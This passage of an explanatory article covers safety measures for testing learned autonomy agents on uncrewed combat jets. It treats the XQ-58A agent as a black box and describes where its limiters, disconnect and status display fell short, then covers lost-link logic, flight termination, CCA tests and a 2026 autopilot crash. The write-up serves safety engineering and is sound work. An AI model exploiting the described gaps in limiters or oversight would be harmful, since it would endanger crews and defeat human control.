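This arrangement lets each person concentrate on one job, but information has to pass between them. In an invented example, the XQ-58A starts closing on the chase aircraft at 30 metres per second. The chase pilot takes one second to notice and two to report it by radio. The remote pilot takes another second to press the switch that turns off the agent, and the datalink adds half a second. By the time the agent is off, the gap has shrunk by 135 metres. An onboard pilot would also need time to react, but there would be no delay from a radio call or datalink. The chase pilot would do better to turn away before making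 the call.

### An agent that could do anything

Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time". They then asked whether the protections around it, which they call the autonomy safety sandbox, could handle every situation.

They did this because a neural network's commands are hard to explain, and because separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone combined them. The analysts also focused on how the team would run the test rather than on the software's internal design.

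The findings about the limiter and the trips, like the argument from the X-62A's safety trips, still apply if developers retrain the agent. But under the assumption, the team has to plan for commands the agent may never give, and may restrict the flight more than it needs to.

For people and conventional software, by contrast, the analysts looked for the reasons behind each unsafe command. Bowers and Thomas give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and should land on an aircraft carrier. Its software has no direct measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it uses the sideslip higher up as a substitute, wrongly classes the crosswind as too strong, and aborts the landing. The remote operator has a report that the wind is fine and expects the aircraft to land, so does not force a landing, and the aircraft runs short of fuel.

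### Commands that are safe one at a time

The analysts' first finding concerned the command limiters. They clipped single commands but could not recognise an unsafe combination.

The limiter could allow an agent to command idle thrust and a 4 g turn together. If the turn produces drag equal to half the aircraft's weight, the aircraft loses almost 10 knots every second. In ten seconds it could slow from 350 knots to about 250, where a 4 g turn might stall it. Rolling while pulling is another example, because it loads one wing more than the other. Designers usually allow less g in a rolling pull than in a straight one, but a limiter that checks roll and g commands separately cannot apply that rule.

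The limiters also had no memory of earlier commands, so they could miss a growing oscillation. In another invented case, the roll rate limit is 60 degrees per second. The agent commands 5 degrees per second to the left, then 7.5 to the right, then about 11 to the left, with each command 50% larger than the last. The first seven commands are under the limit, so if each lasts half a second, the aircraft oscillates for three and a half seconds before the limiter clips a command. Clipping then stops the swings from growing but does not end them, as with the capped network in the NF-15B example.

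Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* reprints the abstract of their earlier paper and reports that the team created new mitigations for the combination problem, but does not describe them.

### A disconnect that was hard to test

The second finding was that the speed and altitude limits of the aircraft's automatic disconnect were hard to change. To test the disconnect, the team would have had to fly the aircraft to the real limits.

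If the minimum altitude were fixed at 5,000 feet, for example, testing the disconnect would require descending to 5,000 feet, knowing that it might fail. With an adjustable limit, the team could set the minimum to 15,000 feet for one flight, descend through it, and still be 10,000 feet above the usual minimum if the disconnect failed. The X-62A's geofence team could test this way because the geofence's floor was virtual and high above the ground.

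A fixed limit also cannot move outward as testers expand the envelope during the build-up. According to the MIT abstract, the original mechanisms could not easily enforce the envelope cleared for the test, so the aircraft needed a new mechanism.

Someone can set adjustable limits wrongly or forget to restore them. Bowers and Thomas still recommend flexibility, and the mistake is easy to guard against if a second person checks the values before take-off. Relying on a disconnect that nobody has seen work is much harder to justify than using adjustable limits.

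### Who is flying?

The third finding, the most worrying for an aircraft with no cockpit, is that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The pilot's display showed whether the autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control.

Suppose the agent stops sending commands while the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The display still shows the autonomy mode as on, so the remote pilot waits for the agent to level off. In five seconds of waiting, the aircraft loses 500 metres, or about 1,600 feet. A pilot on board might have the same display but would also see the ground and feel that the aircraft was not levelling off.

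The MIT abstract describes some of these scenarios as potentially catastrophic. Bowers and Thomas recommended giving the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. Their system diagram includes a report of the agent's commands and whether the agent was in control, which appears to go to the autonomy operator. If so, the remote pilot, who needed this information most, had to ask the autonomy operator for it.

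To hand control to the remote pilot, the aircraft had a scripted manoeuvre that brought its roll and pitch to zero and held its current speed. The abstract reports that this manoeuvre introduced new risks but does not list them. One may be an unnoticed loss of altitude, because zero pitch is not the same as level flight. An aircraft that needs its nose 4 degrees up to hold altitude will sink at zero pitch. At 150 metres per second it would lose about 2,000 feet a minute, with its wings level and nothing on the attitude display to suggest a problem. Rolling to wings level could also be dangerous if the aircraft was turning away from the chase aircraft.

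### Effective but imperfect

Bowers and Thomas judged the three groups of safeguards "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's own mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem, and the team had to cover some of the gaps by adding or changing test procedures.

They call fixes of this kind heavy-handed. For instance, if a limiter cannot detect a dangerous rolling pull, a team could tell the remote pilot to disable the agent whenever it exceeds 2 g in a roll. That would also end many harmless manoeuvres and give the pilot another number to watch. A better limiter would step in only when the combination of roll and g was unsafe. Procedures are also near the bottom of the Air Force's ranking of countermeasures, and on an uncrewed aircraft most of them fail if the datalink does.

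The team had little choice by then because the design was already fixed. The analysis came after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, but Bowers and Thomas recommend doing it during design. It took three sessions of four, five and two days, including some training.

The evidence for "effective" is limited and comes mainly from the analysis, since the paper does not report how often the trips or limiters acted in flight. The case for STPA is stronger, because it found problems that the conventional assessments had left in place. That result may be partly due to the extra attention, though, since testers, operators and engineers working in one room for eleven days would probably have found some problems with any method.

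### What replaces the pilot on board

Every instruction from the ground travels over a **datalink**, which can be slow or jammed, or blocked when the aircraft banks and its wing hides the antenna. If the link fails, the team can use neither the remote disable nor its abort limits. A safety case therefore cannot count them as separate protections against a bad command during an outage.

The aircraft needs **lost-link behaviour**, a set of actions that start automatically when it has received no valid signal for a given time. It might climb, fly to a holding point, wait for the link to return, and eventually go home. With a learned agent on board, the first action should be to disable the agent, since nobody can supervise it any longer. The lost-link logic has to be in the aircraft's flight computer, where an error by the agent cannot affect it.

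The waiting time is a compromise. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft that waits ten seconds travels 2.5 kilometres with the agent unsupervised, but one that waits only half a second may abandon test points because of momentary interruptions.

**Flight termination** is for an aircraft that no longer responds safely to anything else. A range safety officer sends a command to a separate receiver, which cuts the engine or moves the control surfaces to bring the aircraft down quickly. The receiver should share as little as possible with the systems it protects against, including their power supply. Some termination systems also act if they lose their own signal. This guards against a runaway aircraft that nobody can reach, but it also means a radio fault can destroy a healthy one.

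All of these need cleared airspace with few people underneath. The War Zone reported that the 2023 flight stayed within the Eglin ranges in the Gulf of Mexico. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* gives the aircraft a range of 3,000 nautical miles and a top speed above Mach 0.9. At about 515 knots, it could cross 100 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so even a large offshore range would not contain it for long if both its lost-link behaviour and flight termination failed.

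According to the MIT abstract, the planned operations also included flight in civil airspace and periods of human control and conventional autopilot. A sensible plan would keep the agent switched off outside the test range. A speaker quoted in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* argues that AI should not decide to change altitude on an approach through controlled airspace, where everybody's safety depends on following a set procedure.

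The crewed chase aircraft supplies the outside view that the remote pilot lacks, but it is also the nearest thing the drone could hit. The team therefore has to plan for a fatal collision, even over an empty stretch of sea where the worst credible result would otherwise be the loss of the drone. The crew's main protection is their distance from the drone.

The standards for these measures come mostly from the Range Commanders Council, which represents the US military's test ranges. Its Standard 319 covers the design and testing of flight termination systems, 321 covers acceptable risk to people, and 323 covers uncrewed aircraft. Range-safety analysts work out where a failed aircraft could come down, whatever made it fail. Like the black-box assumption, this approach can therefore cover a learned controller without any estimate of how well the network flies.

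Neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor Bowers and Thomas describe the XQ-58A's lost-link settings or its means of flight termination. These safeguards matter to the safety argument at least as much as the limiters do, because they protect people outside the test.

### From the XQ-58A to the combat drones of 2026

The Air Force has since moved on to two larger flight programmes under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October.

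Both aircraft have two layers of software. Flight autonomy includes the autopilot and does the basic flying. Mission autonomy, from suppliers such as Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, turns a person's broad instructions into manoeuvres and directs the flight autonomy. The public accounts do not specify which parts of the mission software are learned. The flights therefore show how teams introduced autonomy in stages, but may reveal little about neural networks in particular.

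General Atomics first tried mission software on an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger. The Avenger flew several times with Shield AI's Hivemind software and took commands from a tablet in an F-22, according to The Aviationist (2026). On the YFQ-42A, the company tested automatic take-off and landing before it reported a flight with Collins software. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) describes how the team switched on the autonomy from a ground console and a human operator then sent mission commands for more than four hours. *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril emphasised semi-autonomous piloting from the YFQ-44A's first flight.

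Weapons testing also proceeded in stages. The YFQ-44A carried inert missiles to check its handling, and later flights checked the data link between aircraft and weapon. In July 2026 it fired an inert AIM-120 at a target that existed only as data, in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, adds that a human operator still decides whether to release a weapon. The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November. With no real target, nobody needed to be downrange of the missile, so the test could concentrate on the release.

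The next flights included other aircraft, which brings back the collision hazard. By September, both types had flown alongside crewed fighters, including F-35s in the YFQ-44A's case (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In October, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A high-level orders, which the onboard software carried out with dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. A fighter pilot in that role is closer to a test conductor than to a remote pilot, because they give orders without flying the aircraft. If an order produces the wrong manoeuvre, somebody else may have to correct it.

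The CCA formation flight mentioned earlier took place on 26 October and used Hivemind. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI did not give the number or type of aircraft. The company expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, which would leave little time to recheck any protection that depends on the updated software.

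### The crash of 6 April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. No other crash of either type appears to have become public by early December.

General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash.

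Investigators therefore tied the accident to the autopilot, not to the software that acts as an AI pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president attributes the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, which the article says was developed for this prototype. However, OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, classed the crash as a malfunction of the drone's AI system. A count of AI accidents based on that database would include this crash, even though investigators blamed the autopilot.

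The public statements do not explain how the miscalculation brought the aircraft down, but weight and centre of gravity both affect take-off. An aircraft 20% heavier than its autopilot assumes stalls at a speed about 10% higher. If the centre of gravity is farther back than assumed, the aircraft is less stable, and a normal correction in pitch can be too large.

The black-box approach assumes that the conventional flight computer works, and the crash shows that this assumption can fail. The XQ-58A team could let the agent issue any command because that computer would limit the commands, disable the agent and steady the aircraft. On the YFQ-42A, the fault was in the corresponding conventional layer, so disabling the mission software would not have corrected it. An aircraft just after take-off also has almost no height in which to try anything else. A new autopilot needs its own evidence that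 it works before it can serve as the fallback for a learned controller. It needs fresh evidence after each change to what the aircraft carries, because loading or firing a missile alters the aircraft's weight and can move its centre of gravity.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash supported the service's policy of accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team had "pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data". Accepting that risk is reasonable when the worst likely result is a lost drone, but it is harder to defend when people are close by, because a similar autopilot fault beside a crewed fighter could kill its pilot. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026)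 reports that both types were due to join Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise, in December.
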